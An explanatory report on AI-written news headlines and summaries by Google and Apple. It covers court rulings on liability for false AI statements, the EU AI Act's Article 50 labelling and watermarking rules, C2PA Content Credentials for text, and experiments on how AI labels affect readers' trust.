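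On 24 September the regional court in Aachen banned the statements in a preliminary order. It adopted the Munich court's reasoning that AI search produces new statements, which Google can check against its sources. The judges added that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have found that the statements were false. That seems optimistic, since the same system had made the mistake. The court also relied on Google's having known about the problem and refused to act, so its order does not show that an operator is liable before anyone complains.

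These cases do not make every unwelcome overview unlawful. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for an incorrect AI Overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

In the United States, platforms' main immunity is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which broadly protects them from liability for what other people post. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers text or images that a platform's own AI helps to make. In *Bouck*, a court let claims go ahead on the theory that generative AI tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts.

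Google also failed to end a US defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that its AI tools produced false statements about him. On 24 July, a Delaware judge let the whole case continue, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, the judge calls AI a "new frontier for defamation law" but does not explore the idea. The judge applied established law and, as in the Cohere case, took the allegations as true for now, so the decision gives little guidance on whose statement an AI answer is.

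### A false rewrite under a publisher's name

The Munich court ruled on false claims about publishers, not on words credited to them, so we can only infer how its reasoning would apply to a Discover headline or an iPhone summary.

Much of the Munich reasoning would apply if someone in Germany sued over an alert like the one that appeared under the BBC's name and falsely said that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Apple's software chose the words, and the BBC could use its original alert to show that it never made the claim. If Apple were not liable, the person might have nobody to sue. The operator might be liable even if its model invented nothing. Some of the accusations in Munich may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that Google had made them its own by rewording them.

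The source credit would make the case against Apple harder. The Munich overview appeared under Google's heading, but an iPhone alert carries the BBC's name and icon. An average user might well think the BBC had taken responsibility for the words, and under the usual test this would count against treating them as Apple's. A court could still decide that whoever wrote the false statement is responsible for it. Otherwise an operator would be safer hiding its role than disclosing it. A label such as "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" would help the publisher and make it easier to hold Apple responsible.

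Apple would find a duty to check after a complaint harder to meet than Google would, because Apple does not monitor the summaries on people's phones. The person complaining would probably have to supply a screenshot and, if possible, the original alerts. Apple might not be able to prevent a particular false sentence, but it could switch off summaries for a type of app, as it did for news apps in January 2025.

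A publisher might also sue over words falsely credited to it. When a Gemini answer has "CBC News reports" before something CBC never reported, that is a factual claim about CBC, which CBC can check against its own coverage. The attribution is less direct when a Discover card shows a false headline, because only the position of PCMag's name implies that PCMag wrote or reported it.

The Munich court based its second refusal on a rule of German law that a court can generally ban an unstated factual claim only if readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Under this rule, PCMag would have to show that its name beside the headline made the inference that hard to avoid. Google could reply that readers can see from a count such as "+11" that the headline covers several outlets, but this reply would not work for a card that links to only one story.

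## What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires of AI rewrites

The German cases concerned false statements that Google had already shown to the public. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies whether the text is true or false. It requires companies to disclose that AI generated or altered certain text, although in some cases only software can read the disclosure.

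The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the article should work in practice. The guidelines include several news summaries among their examples. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Marks for software and labels for people

Article 50(2) applies to the provider, the party that develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name. The provider must mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and must offer a way to detect the mark, which readers normally can't see.

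Article 50(4) applies to the deployer, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must tell people that AI was involved, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. People must be able to notice the label without special software, so a hidden mark added by the AI system's provider is not enough.

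A separate rule, Article 50(1), requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

A newspaper that builds its own summarising tool is both provider and deployer, while a newspaper that buys one is only a deployer. A company can be a deployer without technical control over the system, as long as it decides what to use it for and how.

A platform or broadcaster that only passes on AI text created by others is not a deployer, and adding its own label to the text does not make it one. The European Commission strongly encourages such distributors to keep any marks and labels already on the text, but Article 50 does not make them liable if they fail to.

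Article 50 also applies to a deployer outside the EU that expects its AI text to reach people in the EU. The Commission mentions deep fakes posted on the open internet, but the same reasoning would cover a British newspaper that publishes AI summaries for readers across Europe.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but deployers had no grace period. A newspaper does not have to label AI text it published before 2 August, but the rules cover text it generated before that date and published later.

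The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a local newspaper would risk at most 3% of its turnover.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose provider also supplies the underlying model. Google supplies both the models and the products for its AI rewrites, so the AI Office would probably supervise those rewrites, while a newspaper using AI would normally answer to a national authority.

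Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. PCMag could therefore use Article 50 to complain that Google's headline about the drone ban had no label, but not that the headline was false.

Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October 2026, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Poland's digital ministry. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and impose fines. The report also says that common EU standards for marking are still being prepared, so in some situations companies don't yet know exactly which technical standard they will have to meet.

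### The Code of Practice and its icon

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June, gives the most detailed instructions. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, because the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have assessed it as adequate.

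A company doesn't break the law by not signing the Code. But according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, it must then show in some other way that it complies. It may have to compare its own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information.

Providers sign Section 1, on marking, and deployers sign Section 2, on labels. When the European Commission updated its list on 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Cohere had signed only Section 1, and Apple and Perplexity had signed neither. The signatories of Section 2 included the Lithuanian news sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas, and several Greek news sites.

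Google's choice means it has not committed to the Code's labelling rules for the headlines it writes in Discover. It may still accept the role of deployer, since it could meet the labelling duty in its own way.

Deployers who follow the Code can use a free EU icon or an equivalent label with the letters "AI" as its main element. The icon comes in a version with the word "generated", a version with "modified", and a basic version with neither. In user tests in several EU countries, people found the versions with a word clearer and easier to notice. Bontcheva and colleagues report that the tests also covered trust and perceived authenticity, but do not mention testing whom people took to be the author.

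Marking text so that software can detect it is harder than marking images. An image file can carry metadata (information attached to the file), but the words on a web page or in a chat cannot, so the Code accepts a hidden watermark alone for such text. A text watermark is typically a slight statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which a reader won't notice but a detector can find. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its model Claude, while experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

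A short text does not contain enough word choices for a reliable pattern. The Code exempts anything under 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 English words. The Discover headlines and iPhone summaries that publishers complained about were all much shorter. Providers may also log what their systems produce, which would work for short texts, but this is optional.

Providers who sign the Code must normally let the public use their detectors. For watermarks in plain text, they may limit access to verified experts, including media organisations and fact-checkers, because the results are less reliable. A newsroom could therefore check a long AI answer for a watermark when an ordinary reader could not.

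### Summaries, paraphrases and four-word headlines

Providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing or of changes that leave the original substantially the same. The European Commission counts grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation as exempt. It says that AI-generated summaries do need a mark, as do paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor corrections.

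Google's headline "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again" fits the description of a paraphrase that needs a mark, because it changed the style, structure and meaning of The Verge's headline. The shortened "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" is a less clear case. Google only cut words, but the cut removed the writer's opinion of the product. The Commission also says that editing goes too far when it materially affects a text's meaning, style *or* intent, which would cover the shortened headline more easily.

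A search title that Google copies from a heading on the page does not need a mark, because Article 50(2) does not cover systems that only reproduce or arrange existing content.

Even a very short headline is probably long enough for Article 50(2) to apply, although this is less clear. The Commission excludes "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters", such as single words, image captions and button labels, but does not mention headlines. A caption usually describes a picture the reader can see, while a headline makes a claim of its own. The Commission also justifies these exclusions partly by saying that the law is aimed at deception, and a headline as short as "BG3 players exploit children" can deceive. Google could point out that many image captions are longer than those four words. Even if Article 50(2) covers such a headline, a provider that follows the Code would not have to watermark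 it.

Whether a text needs a visible label depends on what it says, not on its length. A short text falls outside Article 50(4) if it does not "materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts". "US reverses foreign drone ban" communicates a supposed fact in five words. Bontcheva and colleagues likewise require labels for brief phrases, but let deployers put the notice elsewhere in the interface if a label on the text would make the text hard to read.

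### Five AI rewrites under the rules

The table applies both duties to five kinds of AI rewrite. The second column does not account for the Code's exemption for texts under 200 tokens. The last column shows which results come from the guidelines and which have to be inferred.

| AI rewrite | Mark for software? | Visible label on the text? | Basis for the answer on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's own AI summary, checked by an editor | Yes | No | Guidelines |
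| Newspaper's own AI summary, unchecked | Yes | Yes, on matters of public interest | Guidelines |
| Platform's AI headline, shown to many readers | Probably | Yes, on matters of public interest | Inferred |
| Chatbot's news summary, seen by one user | Yes | No | Guidelines |
| Phone's summary of news alerts | Probably | Probably not | Inferred |

#### A newspaper's summary, with and without a check

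A newspaper does not have to label an AI summary if an editor checks it and the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example and defines editorial responsibility as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The review has to deal with the substance of the text and include at least a fact-check. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy or letting a second AI system do the checking is not enough.

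Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a newspaper qualifies. Established media companies can rely on their existing procedures, and Bontcheva and colleagues do not ask other publishers to document the review of each text either. If a summary has no label, readers cannot know whether an editor checked it or the newspaper broke the rule.

The exception therefore covers cases where the newspaper named beside the summary really is what Goffman calls the principal.

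The newspaper must label an AI summary on a subject of public interest if nobody checks it. The Commission gives the example of an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, which needs a label even though a person wrote the article. According to the Code, the label can go at the top of the text or near the headline, and it may cover only the part that AI wrote.

The Commission defines public interest broadly, to include politics, the courts, public health, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. An unchecked summary of Luigi Mangione's arrest would clearly need a label, but one of a darts result might not.

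A newspaper can also lose the exception if AI modifies, supplements or reformulates a text in substance after an editor has approved it, because the Commission then treats the result as AI-generated. A newspaper whose software automatically shortens approved summaries for its phone app would therefore have to check the short versions too, or label them.

The Verge's editors approved their own headline about Copilot, but not the one Google's model wrote afterwards, so Google could not rely on their approval as a reason to leave its version unlabelled. The Verge would not have to label it either, because it never decided to use Google's system. Both conclusions are inferences, since the Commission does not discuss changes a different company makes after publication.

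#### A platform's headline

The guidelines have no example of a platform that writes headlines for other people's articles. The exemption for distributors covers only companies whose role is limited to passing on what third parties created. Google could describe itself as a distributor of the articles, but its own system generates the headlines on Discover's AI cards. The European Commission also says, in a passage on deep fakes, that large platforms and search engines are deployers when they use AI for their own professional purposes. Its example is marketing images, but writing headlines for a commercial news feed seems to fit the description just as well.

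A text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, whether at the same time or one after another. A headline that Google shows to many people in Discover would meet this test, even though the feed is personalised. The drone headline was plainly about a matter of public interest, but "Origami model wins prize" may not have been.

Any such headline that Google shows in the EU therefore needs either a label or a real human review with someone responsible for the result. The notice that Discover used in late 2025 would not be enough, because readers had to tap "See more" to find it. The Commission says information is not clear if people can easily miss it in normal use, such as a notice hidden under layers of menus. The Code requires a label that people recognise immediately, without doing anything.

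How often Google would have to repeat the notice is debatable. Under the Code, a notice at the start of a session or at the first use of a feature would be enough for brief phrases. The Commission's guidelines apply the duty to each output and each person who sees it. A single notice would work poorly in Discover, where AI headlines appear among publishers' own, because readers still could not tell them apart. A small indicator beside each AI headline would satisfy both the Code and the guidelines.

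#### A chatbot's answer

The European Commission places a chatbot's news summary outside Article 50(4) if only the user who asked for it can see it, because the text has not been published. Gemini's answer about the Los Angeles fires, with its false references to CBC News, would therefore need no label as public-interest text. Google would still have to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format and make sure that users know they are talking to an AI system. Users would not learn from either measure that CBC had not reported what Gemini attributed to it.

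Because Article 50 treats private and published text differently, a local newspaper has to label one unchecked AI summary that a few hundred people read, while a chatbot can give a million people slightly different versions of the same false claim without publishing anything. This difference is partly justified because people who open a chatbot know where the answer comes from, but that reason is weaker when the chatbot credits the claim to a broadcaster.

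A news organisation that copies the answer into an article becomes a deployer, and must then check the text or label it.

The guidelines do not settle whether AI Overviews count as published text. Google could compare an overview to a private chatbot answer, because it generates overviews in response to searches and the Munich publishers found different texts on different days. But if Google stores one overview and shows it to everyone who runs the same search, it looks much more like published text.

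#### A phone's summary of alerts

Apple is the provider of the iPhone's summaries, and AI summaries are on the Commission's list of outputs that need a mark. Apple has not signed the Code, so it cannot simply rely on the 200-token threshold, but a regulator would probably not ask more of Apple than of companies that signed.

Apple might also argue for an exemption. The European Commission allows one for content that a system generates in real time and people consume immediately, without anyone storing it or passing it on. The exemption applies only if marking is not technically feasible and people know that AI generated the content. The Commission had video games and virtual reality in mind, and a summary that stays on a lock screen for hours does not clearly qualify.

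For the visible label, the closest example is a chatbot answer that one user sees. Each iPhone writes its own summary, and normally only the phone's owner reads it. The owner is not a deployer, because they switched the feature on for personal use. The rule on chatbots probably does not apply either, because it requires an exchange between a person and the system, and the owner does not ask the summariser anything.

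A regulator could reply that Apple decides how the summaries look and where they appear, and that many phones may produce the same false line from the same BBC alerts. That is a reasonable argument for treating Apple as a deployer. It is a weaker argument that Apple has published anything, since each text still reaches only one person. If Apple has not published the summaries, the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" goes further than Article 50 requires, and Apple could remove it without breaking the rule on public-interest text.

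### A correct label beside the wrong name

The European Commission says that marking focuses on how content was created, "not on who created the content". This is to protect personal data, so that providers don't use the marks to track the people who use their systems. The statement refers only to marks that software reads, but the rules for visible labels also require a deployer to disclose only that AI was involved, not whose AI it was.

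If Google followed the Code exactly and put the EU icon "AI generated" on the card with the false drone headline, readers would see PCMag's name, the headline and the icon. They would learn that AI wrote the headline, but not that the AI was Google's or that PCMag had reported the opposite. Like Discover's earlier notice, the icon could suggest that the publisher was using AI, and so harm PCMag's reputation more than the false headline alone would. Experiments would need to test whether readers draw that conclusion.

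Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the name of the AI system and the company behind it, but only in metadata, which plain text cannot carry. A watermark can help identify the company, since a match in Google's own detector suggests that Google's system wrote the text, but headlines are too short for a watermark.

A publisher that relies on Article 50's editorial exception to leave a text unlabelled should make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. Readers can therefore find out who is responsible for that text, whereas an AI label does not name anyone responsible.

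The person with editorial responsibility also does not have to be the one named beside the text. In theory, Google could have its staff check every Discover headline, name itself as the responsible party in its terms and conditions, and then show the headlines under publishers' names without an AI label. The headlines would probably be more accurate, but readers would have even less reason to think that anyone other than the publisher had written them.

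The European Commission says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or handling correspondence, must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, so that people know who is accountable. Article 50 has no similar rule for AI rewrites, but operators may name themselves in their labels.

A label also does not make a text lawful. The Commission says authorities should judge whether content is illegal under the relevant law, such as trademark law, regardless of any AI label. A company that correctly puts an AI label on a false statement can still lose a case like the one in Munich, where the heading "Übersicht mit KI" did not help Google.

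## Content Credentials: recording who wrote which text

Under Article 50, a company can label a headline "AI generated" without naming the company whose AI wrote it. Content Credentials can record that name. They are signed records of where content came from and how people or software changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for them.

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, according to C2PA's list of announcements. Google joined its steering committee in 2024. The BBC and Google disagree about AI rewrites, but both have backed a system that could record who wrote them.

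### What a manifest contains

The record for one piece of content is called a manifest. In C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, it has three parts:

- Assertions are statements about the content, such as which camera took a photograph or what an editor changed.
- The claim lists the assertions and ties them together.
- The claim signature shows who signed the claim.

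A hash ties the manifest to the exact content. It is a fixed-length number that software computes from the whole text, and changing even a comma changes the number. One assertion holds the hash of the content, and the claim holds a hash of each assertion. The signer signs the claim with a private key, a number that only the signer has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

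If someone changes a word in a signed article, the article no longer matches its hash. The forger can replace the hash, but then the assertion no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim as well would invalidate the signature, and the forger cannot make a new one without the signer's private key. The forger can sign with their own key, but the manifest will then identify a different signer.

When the manifest sits inside the file, the signer lists a range of bytes for the hash to exclude, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this design because checking software does not detect changes inside the excluded range. C2PA tells signers to exclude only the manifest and metadata such as camera settings, so if a signer follows the rules, the hash still covers the whole article.

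Anyone can create a key and attach The Guardian's name to it, so checking a signature requires a way to verify the name. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates, the documents that link a key to its owner. Since 2024 this list has been intended for certificates issued to hardware and software. Readers may therefore see a camera or a publishing tool named as the signer, rather than a newspaper, unless the checking software also uses its own list.

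C2PA's implementation guidance describes another way for organisations to identify themselves, called an identity assertion. A newspaper signs the hash of the content with its own credential. Its signature should generally mean that it authorised the content or actively helped produce it. This comes close to naming the principal in Goffman's sense.

A manifest can also name earlier works as ingredients, and these can have their own manifests. The standard distinguishes a work that someone opened and edited ("parentOf"), a part of a larger work ("componentOf") and material that someone gave to an AI model ("inputTo").

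### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

Unlike an image file, plain text has no separate place for extra data, because it consists only of characters. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA published in January 2026, therefore uses variation selectors to hold the manifest. These are 256 invisible characters in Unicode, the standard for digital text, and they normally select the form of the visible character before them. A byte of data also has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of the manifest as one invisible character after the last word.

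The specification's example hash assertion reserves 4,213 bytes for a manifest. A manifest of that size would add 4,213 invisible characters to a headline.

Unicode specialists object to this use of variation selectors. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for Unicode's technical committee, argues that the method breaks the rules for these characters but is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. The committee had already agreed in general that invisible control characters are a poor way to carry such information.

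Version 2.4 of the specification defines two more methods, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* also supports. Encypher wrote C2PA's text specification and sells services based on it.

The first of the newer methods is for structured text, such as computer code or Markdown, which many publishing tools use. These formats allow comments that readers do not see, or a block of settings above the text called front matter. The signer adds a marked block there, containing either the manifest or a web address where software can find it. Another software library, writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, lists a video subtitle format among those that can hold such a block.

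The other new method is for web pages and suits news sites, where every article has its own page. The manifest goes in the head of the page, a part of the code that browsers do not display. A script element can contain the whole manifest, or a link element can give its address. Encypher prefers the link element. With the script element, the hash also covers the rest of the page's code, so a change to a menu could stop the hash from matching, just as a change to a quotation would.

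### A signed article and a twelve-word headline

Suppose a local newspaper signs an article reporting that the council has postponed closing the Mill Lane library until a review in March. A news feed's model then writes the headline "Council saves Mill Lane library from closure after vote by local councillors". The headline is wrong because the council has only postponed the closure.

The newspaper's signature cannot cover the headline, because the hash of those twelve words differs from the hash of the article. If the operator attached the newspaper's manifest to the headline, a checker would report a mismatch. Even an accurate headline or a sentence copied word for word from the article would fail, because the hash covers the whole article. The newspaper could sign its own headline separately, and a feed could then show that headline unchanged with a valid signature.

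To record the new headline properly, the operator would have to write a manifest of its own, containing:

- a hash of the twelve words;
- an action, "created", with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", C2PA's code for content that an AI system made;
- the newspaper's article as an ingredient, with its manifest;
- the operator's signature.

The operator would also have to choose the ingredient's relationship to the headline. "parentOf" would present the headline as an edited version of the newspaper's article, while "inputTo" would present it as a new text that a model wrote from the article. C2PA's examples of "inputTo" are a prompt and an image given to a model, so "inputTo" best fits an article given to a model to summarise.

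The table shows what a checker would report in four situations.

| What comes with the headline | What a checker would report |
|---|---|
| The operator's manifest | Valid: signed by the operator, made by AI, with the newspaper's signed article as input |
| The newspaper's manifest, copied from the article | The text does not match the manifest |
| The operator's manifest, after someone changes "saves" to "spares" | The text does not match the manifest |
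| No manifest | No Content Credentials found |

The valid report contains more information than the EU's icon or Apple's label because it identifies both the operator and the original article. But the report would be equally valid for an accurate headline, because the software never compares the headline with the article. The software also cannot confirm that the model used the article. A careless operator could list the wrong ingredient, much as Gemini credited CBC with claims while linking to NPR.

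C2PA treats the signer as responsible for the assertions it creates, so an operator that signs is responsible for the statement that its AI wrote the headline, but not for the headline's claim that the library was rescued. A court like the one in Munich would still have to decide whose statement the headline is, although the operator could hardly deny that its model wrote it.

Without a manifest, the headline could have come from the newspaper, the operator's model or a prankster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of origin when present and "silent when absent". The article about Nova Scotia that Cohere's model allegedly invented could not have carried a valid Guardian signature. Users would have found the missing signature suspicious only if The Guardian normally signed its articles and the chat page checked for signatures.

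### Lost, missing and misread records

#### Text that loses its manifest

Encypher designed the invisible characters to survive copying and pasting, but they come after the last word, so a reader who copies only the first paragraph doesn't copy them. Copying a passage from a web page also omits a manifest stored in the page's HTML head. Taking a screenshot or retyping a sentence loses the manifest whichever method the publisher used. If someone pastes two complete signed texts into one document, Encypher's software reports an error because it finds more than one manifest.

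The proposed remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and use the text to find it. The lookup relies on what C2PA calls a soft binding, which can be a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the content, and it stays similar after small changes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using watermarks this way because a watermark, though it holds less information than a manifest, can survive long enough to lead back to it. Headlines are too short for a reliable text watermark, so they would need a fingerprint.

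One kind of text fingerprint is called MinHash. *HaloMark* (2026), a paper about marking the lists of numbers that AI systems use to represent text, offers a 512-byte MinHash as an optional defence against paraphrasing. MinHash estimates how many short sequences of words two texts share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in the two texts, the similarity is:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = number of sequences in both ÷ number of sequences in either

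The library headline contains ten sequences of three words. Changing "saves" to "spares" replaces two of them, so the two versions share eight of the twelve distinct sequences between them, a similarity of 67%. That could be enough for the fingerprint to find the headline's lost manifest. A 600-word article contains up to 598 such sequences. Even if all ten from the headline appeared in it, the similarity would be under 2%, too low for the fingerprint to trace the headline back to the article.

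Changing "saves" to "bans" would also give a similarity of 67%, so a match does not show that two headlines mean the same thing. C2PA recommends that a person review the matches. It also recommends asking readers before looking up a manifest, to protect their privacy.

#### Operators that write no manifest

Operators do not have to use the standard, and Google's seat on C2PA's steering committee does not oblige it to sign the headlines it writes. Signing also takes some computing work and sometimes a connection to an online service, so C2PA advises companies to create manifests only at significant points, such as when someone creates or exports a file. An operator that generates many headlines would have to sign each one, and each iPhone would have to sign its own summaries.

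The EU's marking duty may not change this, because the Code exempts texts as short as headlines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining Content Credentials with watermarks, logs and promises in contracts. A publisher that licenses its articles to an AI company could use the contract to require a manifest for every rewrite, but a newspaper without a licensing deal would not have that leverage.

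#### Interfaces that show nothing

An operator could sign every headline and still show readers only the newspaper's name. C2PA (2025) specifies how software should create and verify Content Credentials, but not how companies should implement them. C2PA introduced an official icon in 2023 and publishes separate advice on how much detail to display. Its conformance program, which began in late 2025, is meant to ensure that products showing a Content Credentials badge handle the data accurately (C2PA, 2026), but it does not help when a feed shows no badge.

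Publishing software can turn a hidden record into a visible label. Pagano (2026), in *Drupal and C2PA*, describes three add-ons for Drupal, a system for running websites. The first reads the signature of an uploaded image and suggests how to classify the use of AI. An editor makes the final choice, the second add-on writes the label, and the third signs the published copies. A news feed could label headlines automatically without Content Credentials, since its operator already knows which ones its model wrote. For readers, the visible label would matter more than the signature behind it. User studies can test whether readers understand such labels.

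#### Readers who mistake a signature for proof

Software that checks Content Credentials tests only whether the record belongs to the content, has the right form and is free from tampering. C2PA's own principles rule out judging whether the recorded information is good or bad. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out that C2PA did not design the standard to establish whether content is authentic, but promotional material and some of the standard's advocates have overstated what it can do.

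A tick beside "Council saves Mill Lane library" could therefore make a false headline more convincing. The ingredient might make this worse by adding the newspaper's name to the record of a text it never approved. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends letting people inspect and challenge the claims in a record instead of reducing them to a badge. For the library headline, "Written by the feed's AI from the newspaper's article" would be more informative than a tick, though readers still would not learn from it that the library might close in the spring.

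### Images first, text hardly at all

Content Credentials are well established for images. By C2PA's count, more than 6,000 members and affiliates of the wider effort had live applications by February 2026. Leica put them into a consumer camera in 2023, Adobe has built them into its Creative Cloud software, and image generators attach them to their output. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026.

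News organisations, too, have been mainly interested in pictures. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026), a report on a summit in Tokyo, covers how broadcasters, including Ukraine's public broadcaster, can prove that footage is real. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) defines media as images, audio or video, which excludes text.

Tools for signing text exist, but few publishers or platforms are known to use them. C2PA's announcements up to the end of July 2026 do not name any that do. Some of Encypher's customers may sign text without publicizing it. Pagano's set-up signs images, but the page with Pagano's own article uses an ordinary tag in its code to disclose that AI translated the text.

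AI companies have mostly chosen watermarks for text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits Anthropic to machine-readable marking for Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses C2PA's standard for images but a watermark for text. According to the United Nations University, Google's SynthID watermarks text as well as photos, audio and video. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Claude's text has no visible label and that users cannot turn off the watermark.

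A watermark is a poor substitute for a manifest as a record of who wrote a text. It can link the text to a company's model, but it does not list the original article or the publisher. *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) explains that failing to find a watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark also flags text that the model only proofread. A reporter's own article could therefore carry the same mark as one that Claude wrote from scratch, whereas a manifest could record the difference.

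Even within C2PA, support for marking plain text is limited. Constable and Hadley reported in January 2026 that Microsoft, a C2PA founder, would argue against enforcing Article 50 for plain text. The final Code nevertheless covers plain text.

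## Experiments on labelling news as AI-generated

Readers cannot see a watermark, and few interfaces show them a manifest, so experiments on disclosure have mostly tested visible AI labels. Researchers randomly assign people to read the same text with or without a label, so any difference between the groups' answers that is larger than chance would explain must come from the label. In most of these experiments, people believe the labelled text slightly less, but their opinions on its subject hardly change.

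### Headlines, and what readers take the label to mean

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines rewritten by AI. They gave ChatGPT the full text of news articles and asked it for a headline and a one-sentence introduction, much as Google's model produced a new headline from The Verge's article about Copilot. In 2023, about 2,000 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, each saw 16 headlines with pictures, laid out like Facebook posts. Half the stories were true and half were false, and half of each kind had ChatGPT's headline instead of the original.

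Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, on six-point scales. One group saw no labels. In other groups, Altay and Gilardi put an AI label on all of ChatGPT's headlines, on half of them, or on half of ChatGPT's headlines and half of the human-written ones. A final group saw the label "false" on the false headlines.

Labelling all of ChatGPT's headlines "AI-generated" lowered their ratings by 0.17 points. Accuracy ratings fell by 0.21 points and sharing ratings by 0.12, though the drop in sharing could have been chance. The label "false" lowered ratings by 0.56 points, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as another word for false. Human-written headlines mislabelled as AI-generated lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, about as much as ChatGPT's own. Without any labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than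 the originals, and most were not confident that they could tell AI articles from human ones, so readers have little reason to suspect an unlabelled AI rewrite.

To find out why the label lowered belief, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment in March 2024 with about 3,000 people in the US and UK. Some participants saw labels without an explanation, and others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated":

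- A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The unexplained label lowered ratings by 0.10 points, and the label with the third definition lowered them by 0.08. The label had no measurable effect with either of the milder definitions. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people who see an unexplained label assume that AI did everything. When asked what the label meant, participants most often said that AI had written the whole article.

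That assumption was wrong even in the experiment, where ChatGPT had written only a headline and an introduction from an existing article. It would be just as wrong for a labelled headline in Discover that leads to a journalist's article. None of the three definitions described an AI headline on a journalist's article, so we don't know whether one that did would also have removed the loss of belief.

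### Trust in the outlet and belief in the article

A label could also damage a publisher's reputation even if people still believe the article. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon measured the two effects separately. They had 1,483 Americans each read one of three articles produced by a start-up's AI system, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented news organisation, "Intelligent Press". Participants saw a label saying that the organisation had used AI, a list of the articles the AI had drawn on, both or neither.

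On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in the organisation was 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it. Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly changed. The loss of trust was largest among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work, while people who did not trust the news at all showed no loss. The readers most likely to lose trust are probably the ones publishers most want to keep. The list of sources largely offset the loss of trust.

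*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result from 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether or not they had to disclose it. Readers could likewise trust PCMag less because of a label that Google had added, if they thought the magazine had added it.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that a label can also reduce belief in the article itself. Their sample was better than those of most experiments, which rely on people who volunteer online. The 3,861 participants belonged to a survey panel that recruits British residents from randomly selected addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This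 report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

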